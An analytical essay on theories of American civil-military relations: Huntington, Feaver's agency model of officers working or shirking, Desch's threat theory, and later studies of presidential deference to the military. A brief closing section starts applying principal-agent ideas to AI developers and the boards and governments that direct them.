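*Democracy at Arms* (Owens 2007) sets out Huntington's argument that American civil-military relations depended on the external threat, the Constitution and the public's ideology, which he described as liberal and antimilitary. He held that the last two had stayed the same throughout American history, so any change in the size of the army or in civilian control had to come from the threat. Liberal Americans nearly abolished their armed forces when the country was safe, and when it was in danger they kept them but remade them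 along civilian lines, at the expense of their military character. Huntington thought a country could fight a world war that way but not a contest that lasted for decades.

The United States prevailed in the Cold War without either of the changes Huntington called for. *Agency Theory* reports Feaver's finding that American society became more individualistic during the Cold War, which coincided with the civil rights movement, a larger welfare state and a dramatic growth in the rights that courts protected. Officers didn't get the autonomy Huntington wanted for them either. According to Owens, by Huntington's own indicators the military became more like a civilian organisation, the officer corps became more political, and civilians habitually intruded on military matters.

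The evidence on autonomy counts against Huntington's theory more than the evidence on values does. Americans could demand more rights from the courts and still respect soldiers and pay for a large army, and this respect and funding were closer to what Huntington thought the country needed. But he also held that civilian intrusion would ruin the military's ability to fight, and the United States maintained forces that could deter the Soviet Union despite decades of intrusion. More autonomy might have made those forces stronger, and the Soviet Union may have collapsed for reasons of its own, but neither possibility supports Huntington's claim that the country could not manage without the change he thought it needed.

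Sulmasy and Yoo point out a further problem. On Huntington's reasoning, friction should have declined once the Soviet threat was gone, but it increased.

### Why the Cold War military mostly worked

According to Owens's summary, Feaver found a wide preference gap during the Cold War. The military still worked rather than shirked, because intrusive monitoring was relatively easy and officers thought civilians would probably punish shirking. This matches the case in the numerical game where the deterrent of 5.6 exceeds the gap of 4.

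The wide gap between what officers and civilians wanted distinguishes this explanation from one based on shared values. If they had wanted the same things, the threat of punishment would not be needed to explain why officers obeyed. Vietnam may be an example of obedience despite disagreement. Michael Desch, a political scientist with a rival theory, notes in *Civilian Control of the Military* that American officers had grave reservations about the war but obeyed civilian orders that led to disaster. Avant's study of the same war, however, found that the Army resisted the president's direction on how to fight it. Officers can accept a war and still fight it in their own way, so whether the military "mostly worked" depends on which decisions one counts.

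The evidence on the cost of monitoring has a similar weakness. Civilians' habitual intrusion shows that they were willing to bear that cost, but it can't also show that the cost was low, because Feaver uses the low cost to explain the intrusion. The 1958 law that took the Joint Chiefs out of operational control is better evidence, since it gave civilians a direct line to the commands regardless of how they used it.

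Feaver relies heavily on Truman's dismissal of MacArthur to argue that officers expected to be punished if they shirked. Truman, though unpopular, fired a war hero and survived politically long enough for the order to stand, so less famous officers had little reason to feel safe.

If MacArthur's dismissal in April 1951 changed officers' expectations, they should have shirked more before it than after, and the record roughly fits that prediction. Before then, admirals had campaigned against the cancellation of their aircraft carrier, the Air Force had ignored orders to plan for slowing a Soviet advance, and MacArthur had argued in public for a wider war. According to research by Desch that Sulmasy and Yoo cite, there were no significant problems with civilian control for the rest of the Cold War.

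But at about the same time, the Korean War brought the services much more money, which left them less to fight over. Fear of losing the mission to the Army and the Navy, rather than fear of Truman, seems to have led the Air Force to start the planning it had been avoiding.

MacArthur's dismissal also seems unlikely to have deterred officers from shirking until 1989, since many generals of the 1980s were schoolboys when it happened. Feaver could answer that officers look at the current president as well as the past, which seems right. But Cold War presidents differed in political strength, so the theory would then predict more shirking under the weaker ones. A single verdict on the whole period can't show whether that happened.

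### What changed in the 1990s

In 1998 Feaver claimed that the end of the Cold War had made monitoring seem easier and punishment seem less likely, and had widened the gap between what civilians and the military wanted. He concluded that civilians would monitor intrusively and the military would shirk anyway.

The numerical game shows what each change contributes. Suppose the gap widens from 4 to 6, the expected chance of punishment falls from 70 to 30 percent, and the monitoring cost falls from 2 to 1. The deterrent under intrusive monitoring is now

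0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4

The military shirks, and civilians monitor intrusively because they get 4 + 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 6.2 if they do and 4.8 if they don't. With these numbers, either the wider gap or the lower chance of punishment would have been enough to cause the shirking, so we can't tell from the shirking which one was responsible. The fall in the cost of monitoring helps explain why civilians kept doing it.

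Owens lists Feaver's evidence. Civilian and military elites disagreed even more than they had during the Cold War. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs much more powerful, and Powell, who held the post, was popular and skilled at politics. Clinton had a poor relationship with the military from the start. The president and Congress also disagreed on security policy, so officers had less reason to expect joint action against them.

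Kohn (2002), in *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States*, supports the claim about punishment. Clinton had avoided the Vietnam draft and once written of "loathing" the military. Kohn thinks no earlier president faced such contempt from professional soldiers, and he quotes a former White House security official saying Clinton was "out-and-out afraid of them."

### Bosnia, Somalia, Haiti and Kosovo

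Disputes over whether and how to use force are the most important evidence for the 1990s, because in them the gap between civilian and military preferences affected decisions that could get people killed. The dispute over gay service members produced the most open defiance, but it concerned who could serve.

In 1992 Congress, the first Bush administration and that year's presidential candidates debated whether to intervene in Bosnia's civil war. Powell, still chairman, opposed intervention in an on-the-record interview with the *New York Times* and then in an article under his own name in October, less than a month before the election. Civilians needed no monitoring to detect his opposition, and they didn't punish him for it. Sulmasy and Yoo report that military historians think the military's open opposition delayed American intervention in the Balkans by four years.

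Powell was trying to influence a decision that belonged to civilians, but he was not disobeying them, because they had not yet decided. If Bush was content to stay out of Bosnia, Powell's article may have suited him while narrowing the options of Congress and of whoever won the election. Feaver's theory treats civilians as one principal, but whether Powell was working against his principal depends on which civilians one means.

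Bush sent troops to Somalia at the end of 1992 to protect food relief. Officers had apparently inflated their estimates of what the mission would need. Under Clinton, after the mission had grown more ambitious, military leaders blamed civilians for refusing to send adequate armour and resources. In October 1993 eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu. The military may therefore have padded its early estimates but given fair warning with its later request. Les Aspin, who oversaw the military as Clinton's first defense secretary, left office soon afterwards. Kohn describes him as undermined and driven out, and according to Sulmasy and Yoo, officers apparently helped.

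Clinton wanted to restore Haiti's elected president, whom the Haitian army had overthrown. American military leaders tried to keep Clinton from sending a large force, and here too they seem to have exaggerated the difficulties. When he sent troops in September 1994, they carried out the decision they had resisted, so an observer could classify their behavior as shirking, working or both.

The 1999 Kosovo campaign, in which civilians picked bombing targets, is the clearest case of intrusive monitoring, but the evidence of shirking is much weaker. According to *Reluctant Warriors* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, pilots kept hitting the same minor targets until the White House allowed heavier attacks on Belgrade. Michael Short, who commanded the air war, obeyed these limits, though he complained that they had turned a 78-hour job into a 78-day one.

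Kohn adds that by then the president was almost cut off from General Wesley Clark, the theatre commander, and that distrust had spoiled Clark's communications with the defense secretary and the chairman. Civilians could evidently control the choice of targets closely while hardly talking to the general in charge of the bombing.

Clark lost his post early, which may have been a punishment. Many fellow officers disliked him, so his removal would fit Bessner and Lorber's idea that civilians can punish an officer more easily when the rest of the military approves. But the removal came after the war, so it could not have affected what officers expected while fighting.

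Some officers were still punished in the 1990s. Kohn mentions two Marine officers who were reprimanded in 1998 for contemptuous words about civilian leaders. He also mentions controversies over the retirement of at least six four-star officers, though he doesn't say that all the retirements were punishments. Sulmasy and Yoo claim only that Clinton could not punish well-known leaders such as Powell. That is enough for Feaver's argument if other senior officers thought they were similarly protected, but a Marine major with a newspaper column probably did not think so.

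### How closely civilians watched

Feaver's explanation of the 1990s depends on civilians having monitored the military intrusively. Some people who agree that the military resisted civilian control deny that this monitoring happened. Kohn writes that the Clinton administration treated the military with fear and deference but also with "indifference and neglect". In his account, the White House decided early on that no military issue was worth a fight. It tried to give responsibility away by choosing defense secretaries who would satisfy Democrats in Congress, the military, the defense industry and finally the Republicans.

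In a 2003 article, Owens summarises Feaver's finding of intrusive monitoring but also states that there was "practically no civilian oversight" under Clinton.

If Kohn and Owens are right, the 1990s belong in a different row of the game's table, the one where the military shirks and civilians leave it alone. That outcome requires a high monitoring cost, but Feaver said the cost had fallen. The disagreement probably comes from treating monitoring cost as one number. Satellites and video links made it easier to find out what a pilot was doing, but they didn't make it easier for a president who had avoided the draft to quarrel with the Joint Chiefs.

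Clinton's officials may well have watched operations closely and left larger questions alone. Aspin tried to change the requirement that the United States be able to fight two regional wars almost at once, which largely determined how big the armed forces had to be. He gave up when critics said the change would encourage America's enemies. Kohn thinks that service chiefs and even some lower commanders had enough political influence to veto any significant change like this. Feaver's description therefore fits the bombing of Kosovo, while Kohn's fits the size and organisation of the forces. The theory can accommodate both, but only if researchers apply it to each issue separately rather than to the whole decade.

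Some of the military's influence may not have come from shirking. *Erosion by Deference* (2021) studies how civilians, including those in the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations, weaken their own control by handing policymaking to the military. A president who adopts the generals' view to avoid an argument ends up with the same policy as one whose generals have outmanoeuvred him. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know what the president would have done if the generals had pressed their views less.

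### Desch's threat theory

Desch (1998), in *Soldiers, States, and Structures*, saw no "crisis" after the Cold War but weaker civilian control than before. His 1999 book, *Civilian Control of the Military*, attributes the change mainly to the threats a country faces, which lie outside the government and the military.

Earlier writers had disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Harold Lasswell feared that a long military crisis would turn a country into a "garrison state" run by soldiers. Stanislav Andreski thought that soldiers with no war to fight or prepare for would meddle in politics. Desch sides with Andreski on external threats and adds threats from inside the country. He predicts the following levels of civilian control:

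| | High external threat | Low external threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low internal threat | Good | Mixed |
| High internal threat | Poor | Worst |

A foreign enemy tends to bring experienced leaders to power, unite civilians and turn the army's attention outward. When the enemy disappears, civilians have less reason to agree with each other or to learn about defense, and the services also start to quarrel. Desch therefore expected low-level friction in the United States after 1989. He thought it would look more like poor coordination than insubordination, and that many disputes would have groups of civilians and officers on each side.

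Desch measures civilian control by who prevails when civilians and officers want different things. This is easier to observe than shirking, but it can give a different result. In Haiti, civilians prevailed whether or not officers shirked. When Clinton wanted to support a treaty banning land mines, the military's opposition prevailed. Desch would count this as weak control even if the officers had only given candid advice. He tries to exclude cases where one side really persuaded the other, and suggests checking whether the same dispute comes back.

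Since both theories predict more friction after the Cold War, the friction can't decide between them. They differ more usefully in other places.

Desch expected the strong external threat of the Cold War to bring civilian and military ideas together and to make civilians trust officers with more autonomy. Feaver found a wide gap between civilian and military ideas, and civilians who habitually intruded on the military's work. If Feaver's description is accurate, Desch was right that civilian control was firm but wrong about how it worked.

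The years from 1948 to 1951 also support Feaver's theory over Desch's. Desch classes the United States as facing a high external threat from 1948 onwards, so his theory predicts good civilian control from the start. But the admirals, the Air Force and MacArthur all resisted civilian decisions in those years. Feaver's theory, in which officers learn from punishments such as MacArthur's dismissal, can explain why control improved while the threat stayed high.

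Desch's theory fits the early 1990s better. Powell's campaign on Bosnia began after the Soviet threat had gone, but before Clinton took office. The president was still George H. W. Bush, a combat veteran who had just won a war in the Gulf, so nothing about Clinton can explain how the campaign began. Feaver can cite Powell's popularity and the stronger chairmanship, which both predate Clinton, but that means Clinton's weakness explains less of the decade than it first seems to.

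The external threat rose again after the attacks of September 2001, so by Desch's theory civilian control should have become firmer. But Sulmasy and Yoo describe continued friction over Iraq and the treatment of terrorism suspects. A terrorist network may not be the kind of threat Desch meant, though he does treat wars as clear examples of high threat. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, Rosa Brooks (2025) finds that relations over the whole period were complex and sometimes contradictory, with no steady trend.

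The theories can also be combined. The loss of an enemy could widen the preference gap, and officers' expectations of punishment could then determine how they acted on it. Sulmasy and Yoo suggest something like this when they write that external threat influences preferences but does not determine whether a difference becomes a problem. This combination seems more plausible than either theory alone, but it is harder to prove wrong.

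Before *Armed Servants* appeared, Desch criticised the principal-agent approach as more a framework than a theory. He also said that it should logically predict constant tension, because it relies on the division of power between the president and Congress, which doesn't change. Feaver's version need not predict constant tension, since punishment, cost and preferences can all vary, but it is harder to show that it is more than a framework.

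### Was the theory built to fit the 1990s?

Feaver knew about the friction of the 1990s before he had a theory of it. His 1996 article opens with the "alleged crisis" in civil-military relations, and his time on the National Security Council staff had overlapped with the disputes over Somalia and Haiti. It is reasonable to build a theory from what one has seen, but the theory then had to fit the early 1990s, so that fit is weak evidence that it is true.

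The Cold War is a somewhat fairer test than the 1990s because the theory did not start from it. Feaver still knew the outcome, though, and he needed to find a different pattern there than in the 1990s. Kosovo is better in this respect because the war began a year after he published his claim, which described a pattern of intrusive monitoring with shirking. Civilians did monitor the military intrusively during the war, but it is doubtful that the military shirked, so his claim was about half right in the one case he could not have known about.

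The small number of cases also limits the argument. Feaver compares two periods and says that three variables changed between them, so the comparison can't show how much each one mattered. The individual uses of force add less evidence than their number suggests, because Bosnia, Somalia and Haiti overlapped in time and involved many of the same people. If officers resisted all three because they distrusted Clinton, or because of lessons they had drawn from Vietnam, these are closer to one case than three. Desch has a larger sample, with 23 cases containing 127 data points from eight countries, counting Russia and the Soviet Union as one. But 13 of the 23, including the United States after 1989, involve combinations of threats that he says do not settle the outcome alone, so that military doctrine may decide it.

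In *Review of Civilian Control of the Military*, Feaver (2000) called Desch's book "a landmark study" that tested a clear theory on an extraordinary range of cases. He reused part of it in his own chapter on the 1990s.

Measurement is the most serious problem. Auerswald and colleagues observe that, apart from coups, the main concerns in this field, including military influence, tension, compliance and monitoring, "seem hard to separate". For example, a researcher could count the same leak as a sign of a wide preference gap, as proof that officers did not fear punishment, and as an act of shirking. The theory would then appear to explain the leak, but the leak would be the only evidence for the explanation.

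Some of Feaver's evidence avoids this problem because it doesn't have to be inferred from later misconduct. Clinton's difficulties with the military were visible in the 1992 campaign, before officers had any order of his to resist, and the Goldwater-Nichols Act dates from 1986. Both gave officers reasons to expect less punishment, but neither shows what officers believed. The best evidence of that would be private letters or interviews from the time in which generals discussed what they thought a president would dare to do.

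The outcome is also uncertain. Nielsen's *Civil–Military Relations Theory and Military Effectiveness* notes that scholars never agreed on how serious the problem of the 1990s was. They might have missed some of it because, according to Desch, Clinton's officials did not want to look weak and officers did not want to admit that they were challenging civilian authority. The same motives could have hidden shirking during the Cold War, when fewer people were looking for it.

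### What would count against it

The game allows every combination of monitoring and conduct, so observing one of them can't refute the theory. A counterexample would also need measurements of the theory's variables. Suppose officers came to believe that civilians would punish shirking more often, and then shirked more, while the preference gap and the level of monitoring stayed the same. Feaver would find that very hard to explain, unless civilians were also punishing officers who worked. But without separate evidence of what officers believed, he could say that they had not taken the threat seriously.

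Whether firing generals reduces civil-military friction is a more practical test of Feaver's theory. The National Interest's *Why the Gap Matters* attributes the friction to changes in warfare and in America's role in the world, and argues that firing a few troublesome generals would not solve it. Feaver's theory implies that firing them should help, at least for a while. MacArthur's dismissal is some evidence for Feaver's theory, but it is limited because it is a single case from the middle of a war.

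Feaver's model is also weak on Congress. According to MountainRunner's *Book Review* (2007), Charles Stevenson's *Warriors and Politicians* criticises the model for failing to account for it. Feaver does count disagreement between the president and Congress as something that weakens civilians, but Congress makes no choices of its own in his game. This is partly why Powell's article on Bosnia is difficult to classify.

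Most reviews of Feaver's *Armed Servants* were kinder. Welch wrote in *Choice*, a journal for librarians, that "agency theory must now be accounted for". This praises the book's importance, but the evidence for its theory could still be thin.

Feaver's description of his purpose partly answers the charge that he fitted the model after the fact. At the start of the chapter on the use of force, in a passage that *Agency Theory* quotes, he writes that the theory "cues us to look for certain things" and to ask questions that a journalist's account might miss. The theory does well by that standard. It leads us to ask whether civilians could punish Powell, which a list of his opinions would leave out, and it exposes the disagreement with Kohn over how closely anyone was watching. But Feaver also made predictions, which need more support than a useful set of questions does.

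His later work with Coletta, which added bargaining over resources to the model, has a similar advantage and drawback. It makes the theory more realistic about what officers do when civilians can see everything, but a general who works under intrusive monitoring while demanding twice the troops is no longer evidence against the theory.

A longer list of cases would allow a stricter test. In a Duke dissertation, Tier (2021) compiled 44 American decisions about the use of force, from the Berlin airlift of 1948 to the campaign against Islamic State, and found that operations were no more likely to turn out well when the military got its way than when civilians did. This undercuts the idea that officers who resist civilians usually save them from mistakes, but it doesn't show why officers resist. To find out, researchers could rate each president's ability to punish before looking at what the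 generals did, then check whether resistance was more common under the presidents rated least able to punish.

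## Later tests and rival explanations of military influence

Feaver mostly tested whether officers resisted civilian decisions. But the military can also get its way through deference, in which the principal (here, civilians) chooses to adopt the agent's preference although it could decide otherwise. When a president defers, there may be no shirking to detect or punish, so better monitoring might not help.

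### Deferring with and without better information

Friend and Weiner (2022), in *Principals with Agency*, asked whether civilians defer to the military because they lack information. If only generals know what a mission requires, a president who doubts their advice has little basis for rejecting it. In that case, training more civilian experts or declassifying more documents should strengthen civilian control. If well-informed presidents also defer, those reforms will achieve less. Friend and Weiner compared one policy area in which the military had a near monopoly on expertise with two in which civilians had other credible sources.

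The near monopoly concerned special operations forces, the small units that carry out raids and hostage rescues. Most military leaders in the 1980s wanted these units to support conventional armies. In the 1983 invasion of Grenada, special operators went in first and suffered 68 percent of the American combat deaths. Congress, advised by serving and retired special operators, then gave them their own command, over the objections of President Reagan's defense secretary. It also created a civilian office to oversee them, but the office depended on the command for information. After the attacks of September 2001, special operators promoted themselves as hunters of terrorists, and the George W. Bush administration adopted this view of their role.

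Civilian leaders had plenty of advice on cyber operations from outside the military. Much of the expertise was in private companies, and Bush put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of policy. Its 2003 strategy was about protecting American networks. In 2006 the military's Joint Staff called cyberspace a domain of war and stressed the benefits of attacking. Obama also began with a defensive policy, but in the summer of 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear facilities. Many investigators attribute the attack to the United States, which has never accepted responsibility. By the end of Obama's presidency, his defense secretary had publicly acknowledged offensive cyber operations against the Islamic State.

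Obama had a firm preference for relying less on nuclear weapons. In 2010 he leaned towards promising never to use them first, but accepted vaguer wording after two cabinet secretaries and the general in charge of nuclear forces objected. A review of the arsenal's size began in 2011. This time White House staff named specific numbers of weapons and asked the military what each would mean for its targets. The military's own analysis eventually showed that it could cover every necessary target with fewer than the 1,550 warheads allowed by a treaty with Russia. Its leaders still refused to publicly endorse cuts unless Russia made them too, and Obama made none. In 2016 he again considered a no-first-use promise, along with cuts to land-based missiles, but adopted neither.

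The 2011 review is the case hardest to reconcile with the view that better information is enough. Obama had the analysis he wanted, and it came from the military itself. Friend and Weiner cite the journalist Fred Kaplan's explanation that Obama feared losing the Joint Chiefs' support for other policies.

### What the three cases can show

Friend and Weiner claim only that a lack of other expertise doesn't explain deference. The nuclear case supports this claim well. The cyber case is weaker because, by their own account, the government separated network security from cyber warfare. Civilians kept many sources of advice on network security, but secrecy and a new Cyber Command gave the military its usual monopoly on cyber warfare. Civilians may therefore have come to agree with the military just as they became dependent on it for information. Most of the debate before Stuxnet is also still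 secret, so we can't rule out that Obama simply thought sabotage was better than the alternatives.

It is also unclear whom Obama deferred to on nuclear weapons. In 2016 the secretaries of defense, energy and state all opposed a no-first-use promise, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs played a minor part in the decisive meeting. Friend and Weiner reply that Obama overruled cabinet members on other issues, including the defense budget. This helps their argument, but a president who overrules one secretary on spending might still hesitate to overrule three on nuclear war.

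The special operations case has a similar problem. Conventional commanders and special operators wanted opposite things, so a researcher could say that civilians had deferred to the military whichever side they chose.

All three cases also end in deference, so they can't show that information makes no difference. Even if independent advice raised the share of disputes that presidents win from 30 to 60 percent, many well-informed presidents would still give in. Friend and Weiner nevertheless conclude that bringing more experts into the debate is unlikely to strengthen civilian control. To support that, they would need to include disputes that presidents won and check whether those presidents had better advice than those who gave in.

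### The price of overruling the military

In the numerical game, monitoring costs civilians something, but giving an order is free. An agency theorist could answer Friend and Weiner by giving the order a price as well. A president would then overrule the military only if

expected gain from the president's own policy > political cost of overruling the military

Suppose a president's policy is worth 10 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, while the military's policy is worth 6 either way. A president who is 60 percent sure of being right expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, a gain of only 0.8 over the military's policy. Good independent advice might raise that confidence to 90 percent and the gain to 3.2. The advice would change the decision if the penalty for overruling the generals were 2, but no amount of advice would if the penalty were 5, because even a president who was certain would gain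 only 4.

So information can strengthen civilian control without helping a president who would suffer serious political damage by overruling the military. This fits the nuclear case. But the explanation would be circular if the president's deference were the only evidence that overruling the military would be so damaging. A better test is to find a president whose opinion of a policy stays the same while the political damage from acting on it changes.

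Drawing on declassified documents and interviews with dozens of former officials and senior officers, Payne (2023), in *Bargaining with the Military*, describes something close to this during the Iraq War. In spring 2006 President Bush told his national security adviser that the strategy in Iraq was not working. The commander there, General George Casey, wanted to hand security over to Iraqi forces and did not think more American troops would help. Bush kept praising Casey's judgment in public all summer, while two operations to secure Baghdad failed. He overruled Casey and the Joint Chiefs only after his party lost heavily in November's congressional elections, and he announced the surge in January 2007.

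Payne argues that Bush had less to lose after the elections, because before them a public split with the generals would have helped the Democrats, whose leaders were also calling for fewer troops. The timing fits this explanation, but the failures in Baghdad had also given Bush new reasons to change course. Some of the evidence that he had already made up his mind by June comes from an interview he gave in 2015, when having seen the problem early would have made him look better.

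### How presidents lower the price

Payne criticises Feaver for treating the cost of monitoring and the chance of punishment as fixed, when presidents can influence both. He finds four ways Bush and Obama avoided an open clash with the military over Iraq.

The simplest approach was to defer to the military. Obama had promised in his campaign to withdraw combat troops from Iraq within 16 months. The commander there preferred 23 months, and Obama accepted the military's middle option of 19.

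Both presidents also bargained with military leaders. To win the Joint Chiefs' grudging acceptance of the surge, Bush promised to enlarge the Army and the Marine Corps. This addressed the chiefs' worry about the strain on their forces, though not their doubts about the strategy. In 2011 Obama's officials haggled over how many troops might stay in Iraq after that year's withdrawal deadline. The military's first figure was 20,000 to 24,000. Over several months it fell to 16,000, with riskier options of 10,000 and 8,000.

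When bargaining stalled, each president bypassed the generals who disagreed with him. Bush's staff consulted Jack Keane, a retired general, and David Petraeus, who was then outside the chain of command for Iraq. Obama's staff turned to General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who helped them develop a plan for about 3,500 troops and another 1,500 on rotation. A president who rejects most generals' advice is in a much safer position if at least one general agrees with him.

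Presidents can also influence the advice before it reaches them, which Payne calls stacking the deck. Bush's national security adviser wanted it to look as if commanders in Iraq were pushing for a new strategy, so that the president wouldn't have to reject their recommendation. A president can also appoint officers likely to recommend what he wants.

During the 2011 debate over troop numbers, Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to the White House that a force of fewer than 10,000 risked failure. Officials feared that critics in Congress would get hold of the memo. Mullen told Payne that it was his best military advice and that he had never thought about its political use. If so, he was working in Feaver's sense, yet his advice made it politically harder for Obama to disagree. Punishing shirking would not make disagreeing any easier.

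Payne chose a war in which public confidence in the military was exceptionally high and the president's political fortunes depended on the outcome. The four strategies probably exist elsewhere, but one war can't show how common they are. Payne also doesn't offer a rule precise enough to predict which strategy a president will choose.

### Do Americans want presidents to obey generals?

Presidents have some reason to fear losing voters' support when the military opposes them. Payne cites Gallup polls from the Iraq War in which an average of 76 percent of respondents had high confidence in the military, compared with 40 percent for the presidency. An experiment published in 2017 found that military opposition to a proposed use of force could reduce public support for it by as much as 7 percent.

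People can have confidence in generals without wanting them to decide, however. For *No Right to Be Wrong* (2021), Ronald Krebs, Robert Ralston and Aaron Rapport asked directly whether the president should defer to senior officers. In June 2019 they surveyed 1,921 people from an online panel matched to the American population on traits such as age, race and education. Nearly 40 percent said the president should go ahead with a mission he thought not worthwhile if senior officers approved of it. Just over half said he should drop a mission he thought worthwhile if senior officers objected.

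The answers depended heavily on party. When officers objected to a mission, 58 percent of Democrats wanted the president to give way, compared with 40 percent of Republicans, even though Republicans trusted the military more. The president at the time was Donald Trump, and many Democrats seem to have hoped that generals would restrain him. In a 2013 survey, under Obama, 34 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats said that a wartime president should basically follow the generals' advice. By 2019, 11 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats said so.

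The format of the question also seems to affect the answers. Payne cites a survey in which about 83 percent of civilians wanted the president basically to follow the generals. The 2013 survey used almost the same words, but only 18 percent of all respondents chose that answer from a list of four. The gap is less surprising if the higher figure came from an agree-or-disagree question, which would have given people no compromise to choose. Either way, 83 percent is a poor estimate of how many voters would punish a president for overruling a general.

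The trend over time is also hard to interpret. Friend and Weiner cite Krebs and Ralston's *More Deferential but Also More Political* (2021), which found that over two decades the public became more inclined to trust the military over civilian leaders on using force. Part of any such change may depend on who was president when each poll was taken, given how quickly the parties changed places between 2013 and 2019.

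None of these surveys measures votes lost, but the president's decision depends on the loss the president expects. Friend and Weiner mention evidence that politicians overestimate how much military endorsements help them. Politicians may also overestimate the danger of military opposition, in which case presidents sometimes defer to avoid a penalty that voters would not have imposed.

### Services with their own ideas

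Civilians might not give an order because of its political consequences. *Principled Agents*, a 2017 article in the journal *Orbis*, examines what happens when their orders are unclear. It builds on Feaver's theory but treats the four armed services as separate agents, each of which interprets ambiguous policy through its own culture. It also follows the bargaining after officers give advice and before they carry out the decision, and considers the wider policy setting before judging whether a service complied.

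If a president orders the military to "show support" for a threatened ally, the Army might send a brigade to train with the ally's troops, while the Navy might station ships offshore. Each could sincerely believe it was doing what the president wanted, and the president might be unhappy with both.

In Feaver's model, two services with the same preference gap, monitoring and fear of punishment should behave alike. The cultural account predicts that they will still differ in ways that someone who knew their cultures could anticipate. It also implies that a clearer order should make their behavior more alike, even if nothing else changes. Threatening harsher punishment should do much less, because officers who think they are obeying don't expect to be punished.

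The Army and the Marines fought the same war in Vietnam by different methods, which fits this account. The Air Force's early Cold War planning fits it less well, because the order to slow a Soviet advance was clear enough that shirking is the better explanation.

Feaver could reply that culture is just a source of preferences, which his model already includes. That reply works when officers know they want something different from civilians, but not when they have misunderstood them. The evidence for the cultural account is still thin. *Principled Agents* illustrates it with two historical vignettes, which can show how the idea works but not how often it is right. Researchers also risk inferring a service's culture from its behavior and then using that culture to explain the same behavior. In a fairer test, they would first describe each service's culture from its manuals and training, then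 predict how the service would respond to a new order.

### Military lawyers after 2001

Sulmasy and Yoo applied the principal-agent model to the military's own lawyers, called judge advocates. In February 2002 President Bush decided that the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the treatment of people captured in war, did not apply to the conflict with al-Qaeda, and that the Taliban would not have prisoner-of-war status. Some senior judge advocates opposed this decision and the special courts for terrorism suspects.

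Sulmasy and Yoo argue that after these lawyers lost the argument inside the administration, they tried to divide the principal by bringing in other authorities who might overrule the president. Some apparently secretly urged private attorneys to sue on behalf of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Some met members of Congress, and at a 2006 hearing the top lawyers of the Army and the Marines criticised the administration's bill on the special courts. Sulmasy and Yoo also suggest that appeals to unwritten international law could serve the same purpose, by letting foreign opinion influence American policy.

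Sulmasy and Yoo also try to explain the preference gap, which Feaver takes as given in his game. Military lawyers once had little to do with combat. After American soldiers killed about 500 civilians at My Lai in 1968, the Pentagon made judge advocates responsible for training troops in the laws of war, and by the Kosovo campaign they were helping to choose targets. The Army alone had 1,600 of them by 2007. Sulmasy and Yoo think human rights groups and law professors influenced the lawyers' views.

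The evidence is uneven. The secret meetings rest on press reports, which is why Sulmasy and Yoo repeatedly use the word "apparently". If judge advocates did secretly recruit people to sue the president, that was shirking. But Sulmasy and Yoo also count as shirking the work of judge advocates who represented prisoners and challenged their detention in court. Those lawyers' job was to defend their clients, and holding back to please the president would have been closer to shirking.

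Yoo worked on the disputed policies at the Justice Department, which is another reason for caution. The article's author note lists only his academic positions, though a footnote cites his book about the period, which is subtitled as an insider's account. Sulmasy was also a Coast Guard judge advocate. Yoo's role doesn't make the argument wrong, but it may explain why the article treats the administration's reading of the law as the policy that lawyers had to follow, even though the Supreme Court had rejected part of that reading the year before.

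Their proposed remedies included putting judge advocates under closer civilian supervision, cutting their budget, and removing or transferring those who resisted. These measures would probably make the lawyers more agreeable. They would also make it riskier for a lawyer to tell a president that a plan is illegal, and legal advice is most valuable when a plan is illegal.

### Does the president's party matter?

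Swain (2014), in *About Face*, proposes that the military is more likely to shirk under a Democratic president, because American officers tend to be conservative and so should disagree more often with Democrats. He repeats this claim in the conclusion, but writes in the abstract that shirking is more likely under a Republican. The abstract is probably a mistake, since his reasoning supports only the claim about Democrats, and citing it as a finding about Republicans would misrepresent the essay.

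Both versions remain suggestions, because Swain did not test them. The essay offers anecdotes, such as MacArthur's defiance of Truman and General McChrystal's departure under Obama. It also outlines a possible study, which would count senior officers who retired or resigned between 1972 and 2000 and compare generals' hostile comments in the press under different presidents.

Retirements would be a poor measure, since most officers retire because their careers are over. Swain suspects that Powell would have stayed on in 1993 if George H. W. Bush had won re-election, but Powell left when his term ended. The design also includes Lyndon Johnson, whose presidency ended three years before the study period begins.

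Friction also occurred under Republican presidents. Powell's campaign against intervening in Bosnia began under the first President Bush, and retired generals publicly demanded the resignation of the second President Bush's defense secretary. Payne adds that the military stalled on President Trump's plans to withdraw from Syria and Afghanistan. The 2019 survey suggests a different partisan effect, in which voters side with generals against a president they dislike. If so, officers could find allies against a president of either party.

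### The orders presidents never give

If presidents avoid giving orders that would do them too much harm, the military's obedience overstates civilian control. Suppose a president wants ten changes in defense policy but drops four because the Joint Chiefs object. If the military then carries out the other six, it has obeyed every order, but the president got only 60 percent of what he wanted.

This complicates Feaver's finding that the military mostly worked during the Cold War. It may have done so partly because presidents didn't ask for what they knew the generals would oppose. To find out, historians would have to establish what each president wanted before hearing the military's objections. That is easier for Obama, who announced his nuclear goals in a speech in Prague less than three months after taking office, than for presidents who kept their preferences to themselves.

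Feaver's game can accommodate this with an earlier move, in which civilians decide whether to give the order. The political risk of giving it would depend on things that researchers can observe separately, such as how close the next election is and whether any respected general supports the president. It may also vary a great deal between presidents, since the removals of 2025 and 2026 show an administration much less worried about offending senior officers than Bush's or Obama's. Monitoring matters only after this first decision, because real-time video from the battlefield can show a president whether officers are carrying out an order but can't reduce the political risk of giving it.

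## AI developers as agents of boards and governments

A state raises its own army, so its right to give the army orders is seldom in doubt. But an AI developer is a private company that spends its investors' money, so before applying Feaver's theory we have to ask who has the right to direct the developer, and on which matters.

An AI developer's board of directors is a principal because it delegates the running of the company to executives. It does so under a charter that states the company's purpose and under fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act loyally and carefully on someone else's behalf. A government becomes a developer's principal only through a law, a license or a contract, and it can direct the company only as far as these allow.

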